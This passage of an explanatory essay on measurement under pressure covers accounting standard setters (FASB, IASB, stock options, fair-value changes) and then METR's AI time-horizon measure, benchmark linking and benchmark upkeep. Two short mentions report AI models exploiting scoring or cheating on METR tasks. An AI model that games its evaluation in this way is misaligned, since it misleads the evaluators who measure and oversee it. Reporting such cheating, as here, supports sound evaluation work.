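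FASB's total fee for 2026 is about $29 million, so a company that makes up 1% of the market pays about $290,000. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million, according to CFO Dive, or about $4,900 each on average, though the largest companies pay far more. No single company can hurt FASB by withholding its share, and a company that dislikes a standard still has to pay. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board ("FASB") Accounting Support Fee* (2025) notes that the foundation has also told the SEC it accepts no contributions from the accounting profession.

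The SEC has to review the fee every year. This protects companies from being overcharged, but it is also the weak point, because it gives the government a way to put pressure on the board. The fee covers a little over half of FASB's budgeted expenses of $55.3 million. Most of the rest comes from publications and investments.

The IASB cannot require anyone to fund it. In 2025 it received £28.3 million. Governments and national funding systems provided 48% of this, companies and other private contributors 9%, and licensing and other earned revenue 43%. The European Commission gave the IASB's foundation £2.6 million, and Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each gave $865,652 on top of their license fees. According to the IFRS Foundation (2025), just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the IASB's standards help pay for them. The others can use the standards for free, and those that pay can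 threaten to stop.

### How a private rule becomes binding

Both boards follow a published due process. The main steps are:

1. The board adds a project to its agenda and discusses it in public meetings.
2. It publishes a full draft of the standard and invites comments, usually for several months.
3. It reconsiders the draft in public and may publish a second one if it makes large changes.
4. It votes, and publishes the standard with its reasons and the reasons of any members who voted against.
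5. After companies have used a major standard for some years, it reviews whether the standard works.

The recorded vote shows when board members disagree. In December 2025, for example, FASB adopted guidance on interim reports with the votes of five of its seven members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Corporate Interim Disclosures Clarified by Accounting Board* (2025). At the IASB, a committee of trustees also checks that the board followed the steps. The committee can hear complaints about how the board reached a decision, but it has no say over the accounting. As with financial benchmarks, consultation is weak because companies and audit firms write most of the comment letters and investors comparatively few.

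FASB's standards need the SEC's recognition to be binding. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC may recognize a private body's principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain conditions, such as keeping its standards up to date. The SEC (2003) decided that FASB met them. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a US government report, points out that the SEC kept the power to set accounting standards itself. The SEC can also recognize other bodies, so FASB could lose its role without any change in the law.

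In 1978 the SEC declined to enforce a FASB standard on how oil and gas companies account for unsuccessful drilling, after small producers and other parts of the government objected. FASB had to suspend the main part of its rule.

In Europe, a 2002 law requires listed groups to use the IASB's standards, but each new standard applies only after the EU endorses it, so the EU can reject a standard or remove parts of it. The boards that set accounting standards can't discipline companies, unlike FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organization. Regulators, auditors and courts enforce the standards, so a company can't bargain with a board over its own penalty.

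### Restating the past

A new accounting standard can change reported profits even if the business hasn't changed. To keep results comparable, the boards set a transition date and specify how companies must treat earlier years.

Suppose a software company signs a three-year contract for $30 million at the start of 2025. The old standard lets it report $24 million of revenue in the first year and $3 million in each of the next two. A new standard, which takes effect in 2026, spreads the revenue evenly. The company's accounts will depend on the method of transition:

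| Revenue reported ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate earlier years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adjust the opening balance in 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Apply the new rule to new contracts only | 24 | 3 | 3 |

Restatement gives investors the cleanest comparison, but the company has to work through old records to do it. The second method is cheaper. The company leaves 2025 alone and subtracts $14 million from its accumulated profits at the start of 2026. Revenue then appears to fall from $24 million to $10 million, and $14 million of revenue appears in two different years. Applying the new rule only to new contracts is cheapest, but the company has to use two sets of rules until the old contracts end.

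The boards sometimes let companies choose how to apply new guidance. For example, companies can apply American guidance on certain preferred dividends either to new dividends only or by a limited form of restatement, according to EY (2026). The guidance takes effect for financial years beginning after December 15, 2026. The choice saves money but makes it harder to compare companies that have chosen differently.

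FASB handled its major 2018 revenue standard better. Companies that adjusted only the opening balance also had to publish what that year's figures would have been under the old rules. This is linking, because the same company applies both standards to the same period. Accounting has an advantage over a price index here, since a company keeps its contracts and can recalculate its old results years later.

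### The stock option retreat of 1994

Until the 1990s, companies measured the cost of an employee stock option by subtracting its exercise price from the current share price. Most options let employees buy at the current price, so the difference was zero and companies reported no cost. But investors would pay for such an option because the share price might rise.

FASB proposed in June 1993 that companies estimate the value of employee stock options and deduct it from profits. It had received more than 500 letters before it published a draft, and technology workers held a protest rally in Silicon Valley, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. The six largest accounting firms wrote a joint letter expressing concern. Companies objected that options cost them no cash, that nobody could value them reliably, and that start-ups would no longer be able to attract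 staff.

The first two arguments were weak. Companies already deducted other costs they paid in shares, and an estimate with some error is usually better than recording zero. The third was about the rule's effects on industry, which have no bearing on whether options are a cost. Congress can subsidize start-ups openly if they deserve support.

Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced one bill to exempt options from FASB's proposal and another to require the SEC to approve every new standard. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to stop. The resolution had no legal force, but FASB needed the SEC's support to resist it. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had backed the proposal but now advised the board not to risk its future by pursuing it.

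FASB dropped the requirement in December 1994. The standard it issued the next year encouraged companies to deduct the cost, but let them disclose it in the notes to their accounts instead. Few chose to deduct it, which would have lowered their reported profits. Independent members and due process had produced a proposal that FASB still thought was right, but they couldn't protect it once the regulator that made FASB's standards binding withdrew its support.

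Analysts could use the notes to subtract the cost themselves, and companies could later use them to restate earlier years. Although FASB had lost the argument over the headline number, it had preserved the data needed to correct it. Similarly, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the Chained CPI alongside the old index and left politicians to choose between them.

### The House vote of 2004

FASB tried again after Enron's collapse. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told senators in 2002 that the 1994 intervention let companies like his inflate their reported profits, according to a statement by senators quoted in CFO. Several companies had started deducting the cost voluntarily, and the IASB was adopting a similar rule.

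Opponents again went to Congress. In July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to limit the new rule. NCEO's *House Votes to Block Options Expensing; FASB Says Delay Possible* explains that under the bill, companies would have had to deduct only the options of their five top executives and assume that the share price had zero volatility.

This technical assumption would have made a huge difference. Consider a five-year option to buy a $50 share for $50, with an interest rate of 4% and no dividends. The usual formula for valuing options, Black–Scholes, gives about $20.60 if the share has a volatility of 40%, which is plausible for a technology company. With zero volatility the formula becomes:

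50 − 50 × e^(−0.04 × 5) = $9.06

The bill would therefore have cut the reported cost of each such option by more than half. Zero volatility means that the share price rises steadily and never falls, so nobody would need an option to protect them from a fall. The assumption seems to serve only to lower the reported cost.

The Senate didn't take up the bill. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) gives much of the credit to Richard Shelby, the head of the Senate Banking Committee, who opposed the bill. Two Republican and two Democratic senators also introduced a resolution supporting FASB, according to Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004). This time the SEC backed FASB throughout, and FASB issued the rule in December 2004.

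The levy helped too. FASB chair Robert Herz told PLANSPONSOR that some companies hoped to obstruct the board by refusing to pay. Under the old system they could have stopped contributing, but refusing to pay the levy would have broken the law. We can't tell how much the levy mattered, because Enron had changed the politics at the same time. With a different chairman of the Banking Committee, FASB might well have lost again.

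Companies still took advantage of the transition. The rule covered new options and those that employees hadn't yet fully earned, so hundreds of companies let employees finish earning their options before it took effect. The SEC also gave companies up to six more months to comply. A company that let employees earn options early could keep part of the options' cost out of its profits permanently, so investors had to read the notes to its accounts to compare it with others.

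### The IASB's weekend rule change of October 2008

The financial crisis put much more pressure on both boards. Under fair-value rules, a bank must report certain assets at the price they would sell for today and deduct any fall in value from its profits. Prices of mortgage-related assets collapsed in 2008. Banks argued that these were panic prices and that reporting them made the crisis worse, because the losses reduced the capital that regulators require banks to hold. Investors who wanted to know whether a bank was solvent still had good reason to want those prices.

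European banks' second complaint was more persuasive. American rules let banks, in rare circumstances, move assets out of the category that required fair values, and the IASB's rules didn't. On October 7, EU finance ministers demanded the same treatment. The European Commission was ready to change the standard in EU law if the IASB refused, which would have created a separate European version of rules meant to be the same everywhere.

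The IASB's trustees let the board skip its due process. On October 13 the board changed the standard by 11 votes to 2, without publishing a draft or inviting comments. The Commission endorsed the change two days later.

The new rule also went further than the American one, because banks could backdate the move to July 1. If an asset fell from €100 million on July 1 to €80 million on September 30, a bank that already knew about the fall could decide in October to date the move to July 1 and leave the €20 million loss out of its third-quarter profits. Deutsche Bank avoided about €845 million of write-downs this way and reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the quarter instead of a loss of roughly €750 million. Peter Fiechter later studied 219 European banks and found that about a third had used the new option.

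We know what the rule did for Deutsche Bank because the IASB required banks to report the current value of the assets they had moved and the gains or losses they would otherwise have shown. The IASB dropped consultation but kept disclosure, which had also survived the stock option dispute.

The members' fixed terms and salaries were of little use, since nobody had threatened their jobs. The Commission had threatened to stop recognizing the standard, and the trustees, who were supposed to protect the board from such pressure, waived the process. It's unclear whether refusing would have been better, since a European version of the standard might have been laxer and could have lasted for decades.

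The trustees later gave up their power to let the board skip consultation. They can still shorten a consultation to less than 30 days if 75% of them agree. The trustees had proposed the Monitoring Board before the October dispute, and it started work in early 2009. It gives regulators a regular way to raise complaints, but its members include the European Commission, which had forced the October change.

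### FASB's three weeks in 2009

American banks also wanted relief from fair-value accounting. Congress had reminded the SEC in October 2008 that it could suspend the fair-value standard, and ordered it to study the question. In its report that December, the SEC advised against suspension but recommended improvements, including changes to the rules on when a bank must deduct a loss from its profits.

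At a hearing on March 12, 2009, members of both parties on a House subcommittee chaired by Paul Kanjorski told Robert Herz to change the rules within three weeks or Congress would do so itself. Another bill would have given authority over accounting standards to a new board that included the Treasury secretary and the heads of the banking agencies.

FASB published its proposals five days later and gave the public about two weeks to comment. It voted on April 2, three weeks after the hearing. One change gave companies more freedom to disregard prices from distressed sales. The other revised how they reported losses on bonds they didn't intend to sell.

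Suppose a bank paid $100 million for a mortgage bond that would now sell for $60 million, and it expects borrowers to leave $10 million unpaid. Under the old rule, if the bank judged the fall in price to be lasting, it had to deduct the full $40 million from its profits. Under the new rule, it deducted only $10 million and reported the other $30 million in a separate part of the accounts. American bank regulators mostly ignored that part when they calculated capital, so the bank also looked safer to them.

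FASB, which then had five members, passed this change by three votes to two. The dissenters, Thomas Linsmeier and Marc Siegel, published their objections. FASB also refused to suspend fair values, and required banks to show the whole $40 million loss in the income statement before subtracting the part they could report elsewhere. Investors could still find the full loss, though they would miss it if they looked only at profit.

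Herz later defended the changes as work that FASB had already planned after the SEC's study. His defense has some merit. The distinction between the two kinds of loss is reasonable, because borrowers may repay a bond in full even if nobody wants to buy it today. But the study doesn't explain why FASB needed to finish in three weeks. The *Wall Street Journal* found that 31 financial firms and trade groups had spent $27.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2009, on this and other issues. Both the intent and the effort that Carpenter and Moss look for were present, and the timing makes it very likely that the pressure at least sped up the changes.

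The levy had no effect on this outcome because Congress was threatening to take away FASB's authority, not its money. No private body can protect itself against that threat. FASB did consult, though too briefly to give investors much chance to organize, so its process held up somewhat better than the IASB's.

Ordinary consultation can also favor the banks. In 2010 FASB proposed extending fair value accounting to most loans. It received more than 2,800 letters, mostly opposed and many from banks, and dropped the idea in early 2011. FASB had followed every step of its process, and the critics may have been right that market prices are little help in valuing a loan a bank intends to keep. Due process is valuable because it guarantees that opponents can be heard, but it can't make both sides equally well organized.

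### Research on quieter influence

Hearings and votes are easy to see. Researchers have also looked for influence that attracts less attention.

Stephen Zeff's *The Rise of "Economic Consequences"* (1978) used case histories to show how lobbying had changed. Companies had once argued mainly about which method was better accounting, but increasingly they argued that a proposed standard would hurt investment, jobs or competition. In one of the clearest cases, the board that preceded FASB tried to require a single method of reporting a tax credit for investment, and Congress passed a law in 1971 that let companies choose their own. Case histories show in detail how pressure works, but historians tend to study the bitter disputes, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often a board gives in or how often companies get what they want without a dispute.

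In *Towards an understanding of the role of standard setters in standard setting* (2013), Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna statistically compared the backgrounds of FASB members and SEC commissioners with the standards FASB proposed while they served. They classified the proposals using comment letters in which the largest audit firms discussed whether each would make accounts more relevant to investors or less reliable. Members who had worked in financial services tended to propose standards that increased relevance and reduced reliability, partly because they favored fair values. Members with ties to the Democratic Party tended to do the opposite, but only when the analysis did not control for experience in finance.

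The result held when Allen and Ramanna left out any one person. Still, only a few dozen people have served on FASB, and finance grew more important to the American economy over the same years, which could have encouraged fair values whoever the members were. The study also doesn't show that anyone was serving a former employer. Banks fought hard against fair values in 2008 and 2009, so members with a financial background weren't simply doing what the financial industry wanted. It is quite plausible, though, that appointments affect standards even when members have cut their ties.

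Ramanna's *Political Standards* (2015) describes accounting as a "thin political market", in which company managers have a lot at stake and most of the expertise, while the public has little idea that a decision is being made. Managers can then shape a rule without having to overcome opposition.

His best evidence concerns company takeovers. Suppose a company pays $1 billion for another whose net assets are worth $300 million. The extra $700 million is called goodwill. Until 2001, many companies avoided reporting goodwill by using a method called pooling, which added the two companies' accounts together. In 1999 FASB proposed banning pooling and making companies deduct goodwill from profits over at most 20 years, which would be at least $35 million a year in this example. Companies complained, and members of Congress took up their cause. FASB still banned pooling in 2001, but dropped the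 yearly deduction. Instead, companies would deduct goodwill only when it had lost value, which their managers would judge largely from their own estimates.

In a 2008 paper, Ramanna used records of political donations to link companies that supported pooling to the members of Congress who pressed FASB. He found that these companies tended to support the new test for goodwill, more so when it would give them more discretion. Ramanna and Ross Watts later studied companies whose market value had been below their book value for two years in a row, which suggests that their goodwill had lost value. More than two-thirds recorded no loss.

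Douglas Skinner questioned Ramanna's interpretation in a published discussion of the 2008 paper. FASB had been moving towards fair values for years, so it might have chosen the same test without any lobbying. The old deduction was also fairly arbitrary, since goodwill doesn't wear out on a fixed schedule, and many analysts ignored it. Companies that reported no loss may have had information that the stock market lacked, although it would be surprising if that explained most of the cases. The donations and letters are good evidence that companies wanted the result and worked for it, but weaker evidence that FASB would otherwise have chosen differently, and Carpenter and Moss would require evidence of that too.

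### Pressure on FASB in 2025 and 2026

The most recent attack on FASB used its funding as leverage. A standard issued in 2023 requires companies to disclose more about the income taxes they pay, including a separate figure for each country or state that receives at least 5% of the total. Fifteen Republican members of the House had opposed it because foreign competitors could learn about American companies' tax strategies.

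In July 2025, House Republicans proposed barring the SEC from approving FASB's budget until FASB withdrew the standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025). The SEC has to review the fee each year, so this would have threatened FASB's largest source of income without repealing any of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that the threat was "unprecedented". The method does seem to be, although the bills of 1994 and 2009 would have done more lasting damage to FASB's independence.

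The spending law that President Trump signed in November 2025 left out the provision. FASB didn't change the standard, and companies began using it in their 2025 accounts. Time also helped protect the standard, because companies had less to gain from repeal once they had collected and published the data.

The pressure has since become milder. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, stressed that companies need to disclose only "material" tax details, even when other details exceed the standard's thresholds. This principle applies to all accounting standards, but emphasizing it here gives companies more room to leave things out. A House committee's spending bill for 2027 omits the funding threat, but its accompanying report tells the SEC to recommend ways to revise the standard,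 according to Flook and Leddy in *House Panel Advances Bill Slashing IRS Enforcement Budget, SEC Funds*. If the SEC does so, FASB would receive the request from the regulator it most depends on.

The SEC has become less independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president much more power to fire the heads of agencies that had long operated independently (Stohr 2026, *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*). FASB's members work for a private foundation, so the president can't fire them the way he fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But he now has more control over the SEC, which can decline to recognize FASB's standards.

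The SEC has more control over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, than over FASB, and has used it to cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and the fee that supports it by 18.4%. FASB's fee also fell, by 11%, but its planned spending barely changed. Castonguay saw ordinary cost-cutting at FASB, but thought the audit regulator was meant to do less with its smaller budget. So far FASB has resisted pressure. In June 2026 Jones refused to delay another unpopular standard, which makes companies break down their main expenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026).

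### The IASB's money problem

The IASB's voluntary funding makes it easier to pressure. Since 2007 the SEC has let foreign companies listed in the United States use the IASB's standards without also showing their results under American rules. In September 2025 SEC chairman Paul Atkins, who also sits on the Monitoring Board, warned that he might reconsider this if the IASB didn't get "full, stable funding", according to Thomson Reuters.

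His complaint was partly about the International Sustainability Standards Board, which the IASB's foundation created in 2021 to write rules for reporting on climate and similar risks. ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board* reports that Atkins said supporting it shouldn't distract the foundation from funding the IASB, and that its standards shouldn't become a "backdoor" for political or social agendas.

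The foundation's accounts partly support him. In 2025 the IASB ran a deficit of £1.4 million while the sustainability board had a surplus of £2.5 million, and the foundation ranked funding as its greatest risk. But contributors specify which board their money is for, so closing the sustainability board wouldn't redirect its donations to the IASB, and might leave the IASB paying more of the costs they share. The foundation had £49 million in reserves, enough to run both boards for about nine months. A regulator can reasonably ask whether a standard setter will survive, but he coupled that question with a demand about the foundation's other work.

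The foundation has responded mainly by cutting costs. Its staff fell from 369 to 321 during 2025, and each board will shrink from 14 members to 10. Andreas Barckow left as IASB chair in June 2026 after one term. The IASB declined to explain his departure when announcing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Accounting Board Chair Barckow to Leave After First Term* (2025). There is no evidence that anyone forced him out. His successor is Sam Woods, who previously ran Britain's bank regulator. Each appointment will matter more on a smaller board, including to anyone who hopes to influence it.

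In August 2026 the trustees approved a five-year plan that lets the IASB draw on its reserves while they look for steadier income. The IFRS Foundation (2026) wants contributions from every jurisdiction that uses the standards and from "capital market participants" that benefit from them, as well as more money from licensing. Asking more governments to pay would make the IASB less dependent on any one of them. Asking market participants is riskier, because they include the companies, banks and audit firms that lobby the board, and the IASB would again need the goodwill of people whose reported profits depend on its standards. A small compulsory fee on listed companies would be safer, but each country would have to pass its own law to collect it.

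## Keeping AI scores comparable when the tests change

Evaluators can give a new test to old models so that their scores can be compared with those of newer models. But AI companies withdraw their older models, and the ones that remain may not work with the new test software.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has faced both problems with its best-known measure, the time horizon. It published the first version in March 2025. Models improved so fast that METR introduced harder tasks in January 2026 and again that November.

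### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
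2. It connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers then look for runs where the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and change those scores if necessary.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

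The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about 12 minutes.

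Measuring in human time makes it easier to change the tasks, because an hour of skilled work means roughly the same on any set of tasks. A score of 60%, by contrast, means little once people stop using the benchmark it came from. Human time is still a much less stable reference than Planck's constant, because it depends on whom METR hires and how hard those people try.

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, although some rest on very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the time it takes the best horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

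This makes sense, because multiplying every task length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and doesn't change the growth rate. Errors that differ between short and long tasks can change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

### The January 2026 version

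The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could easily cheat on, so METR was correcting errors and revising the measure at the same time. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

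METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because their makers had withdrawn them, because they would have needed a very different scaffold, or because they had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Some of the estimates moved a lot:

| | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
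| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The later GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The old intervals were also so wide that staying inside them proves little. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

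Estimated horizons fell for old models and rose for new ones, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so horizons grew about 6.9-fold a year on the new version, compared with 4.6-fold on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it added them without strict selection rules.

Both versions gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019. This match is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks, because METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both trends, which guaranteed some agreement.

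METR did a better job of separating the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software. It ran several models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and three of them on the new tasks with both. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 minutes with the new software. Changing the software lowered the horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones, so most of the shift came from the tasks.

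This is linking by overlap, but METR didn't rescale the new results to match the old ones, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics does when it introduces a new basket. Statisticians lose nothing by rescaling a price index because it can start from any number. METR's results are in minutes, and one model's estimate rose 55% on the new tasks, so the two sets of tasks don't measure minutes in quite the same way. METR published both sets of estimates, which left the gap visible.

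### Running out of long tasks

The expanded version lasted only a few months before METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the few long ones it fails determine where the curve crosses 50%, and METR had mostly guessed how long those tasks would take a person.

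The choice of statistical method also matters more near saturation. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR (2026). In May METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

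The November 2026 update introduced much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is not surprising, since it falls between the January version's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

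Similar growth rates don't show that the levels match, though. If METR had overestimated the length of every new task by 50%, the 27 hours should be 18, but the doubling time on those tasks would be the same. Researchers can check the levels by comparing the same models' results on both sets of tasks, ideally using models with horizons well below 16 hours, where the old set still works. Without that comparison, they can't tell how much of the rise from 12 hours on the old tasks to 27 on the new ones is real progress and how much comes from the change of test.

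METR also added work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure, so results like these are hard to place on the same curve. Keeping the horizon comparable could mean leaving out more and more of the work that people care about.

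Horizons are also hard to compare over long periods because METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalyzed 26 models on the 228 tasks. For AI models, difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that ability grew steadily.

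### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks don't record how long their tasks take people, so evaluators need another way to compare a model tested in 2023 with one tested on different questions in 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

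Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the index maker has to choose them, for instance by assigning set values to two models.

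Suppose we test each of four models on an old benchmark, a newer and harder one, or both. We set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | – | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model 3 | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| Model 4 | – | 73% | 4 |

Rearranging the formula gives α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)). On the old benchmark, this puts the first three models at 0, 2 and 3. Models 2 and 3 also took the new benchmark, which gives two equations:

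α(2 − D) = −1 and α(3 − D) = 0

The new benchmark therefore has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. Model 4 scored 73% on it, which puts its capability one unit above the difficulty, at 4. Models 1 and 4 were never tested on the same benchmark, but the formula predicts that Model 4 would score 98% on the old one and Model 1 about 5% on the new one.

The comparison depends entirely on Models 2 and 3. Without them, the new benchmark could have any difficulty and Model 4 any capability. With only one of them, there would be one equation for two unknowns. An error in their scores on one test also affects the estimates for models that never took that test. Suppose Models 2 and 3 had both seen the old benchmark's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73% and 88% on it. Their true capabilities would be 1 and 2, and the new benchmark's difficulty would be 2. Model 4's capability would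 then be 3 instead of the inflated estimate of 4, even though Model 4 never took the old benchmark.

Saturation causes a different problem, which is that scores barely change as strong models improve. If the old benchmark has 500 questions, a model needs about 116 more correct answers to move from a capability of 0 to 1, but only about 6 more to move from 4 to 5, a difference that luck or a few mistakes in the answer key can easily produce. A perfect score would correspond to infinite capability, so a saturated benchmark can show that a model is good but not how good. Linking the two benchmarks therefore requires models that score in the middle of the range on both, and there may be few of those when the new benchmark is much harder.

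A single scale also assumes that models differ mainly in one general ability. A model trained intensively for programming may do much better on programming tests than expected from its other scores. Its place on the scale then depends on how many programming tests the index includes.

### Replacing a benchmark or changing an index

Benchmark makers can also replace a test without linking the old and new results, which is sometimes reasonable. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests a different skill from the first two versions, so a combined score would hide the change. But if the new version tests the same skill, readers without a link can't tell whether a model that scored 90% on the old version is better than one that scored 30% on the new one.

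Linking old and new scores often takes little effort, since evaluators can immediately run a new benchmark on the models that took the old one. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by contrasting benchmarks with training data, which developers can replace only by retraining the model.

An index that averages several benchmarks keeps its name and scale when the benchmarks change, so readers may not realize that old and new scores aren't comparable. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of seven benchmarks and 95% on each of three saturated ones, for an average of 70.5%. If the index maker replaces the saturated ones with three harder tests on which the model scores 20%, the model's average drops to 48%, even though the model hasn't changed.

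People would probably notice a drop that large, but a smaller change could alter the ranking without attracting much attention. If two companies are tied on nine benchmarks and one leads by 10 points on the tenth, it leads the index by 1 point. Replacing the tenth benchmark with one where its rival is 10 points ahead would put the rival ahead by 1 point.

The Epoch Capabilities Index should handle such replacements better, because its formula accounts for how hard each benchmark is. But every new score can change the difficulty estimates, which can in turn change the capability estimates for models that nobody has retested. A company that quotes its model's index score in March may find a different one in October. Index makers can avoid confusion by dating each version, keeping old versions available and publishing a table that compares the same models under the old and new versions, as the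 Bureau of Labor Statistics did for its new weights.

### Who keeps benchmarks up to date

Many benchmark makers do not revise their tests. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would soon learn any published question, so he estimated an expiration date for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

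The developers knew that benchmarks become less useful over time. Li and colleagues had tried to limit the conversation to changes in the meaning of concepts such as harm, but the developers kept bringing up leaked questions and saturation. The developers didn't maintain their benchmarks because it cost too much and brought little reward. One had planned to keep improving a benchmark but gave up because there was no way to tell whether anyone used it.

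The industry developers didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their companies' products either. They relied on internal tests, which they updated with user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The tests that companies maintain best are therefore often ones outsiders can't see.

Five interviews can't show how common this is, especially since Li and colleagues found the participants through professional contacts and social media. But the explanation is plausible, because researchers get much more credit for publishing a new benchmark than for maintaining an old one. A company that offers to pay for the upkeep of a neglected benchmark may therefore face no competition for the job, which leaves an opening for capture.

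San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure for retiring benchmarks or updating parts of them. It starts from seven possible reasons: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, too many wrong answers, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold and changes in the meaning of a concept. For example, other researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, but in only about 6.5% of its questions overall. That might justify replacing only the virology section.

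The reviser would then publish a report with its reasons, a timetable, any alternative benchmarks and advice on interpreting past results. It would notify users through the channels where the benchmark first appeared. Every mention of a benchmark would include its version number. If a model's developer reported a score before a new version came out, readers would assume the score came from the old version.

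A government agency or industry panel could also retire a benchmark, even against its makers' wishes. The makers could then appeal, and San Joaquin and colleagues want a board of independent experts to take part.

The proposal is sensible but leaves the reviser a lot of freedom. It deliberately sets no thresholds for saturation or wrong answers, and compares its criteria to case law, which develops through precedent. A panel could retire a benchmark with a 6% error rate, keep another with 10%, and defend both decisions. Advice on interpreting old results is also a poor substitute for running the same models on both versions.

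### Choices that could favor one company

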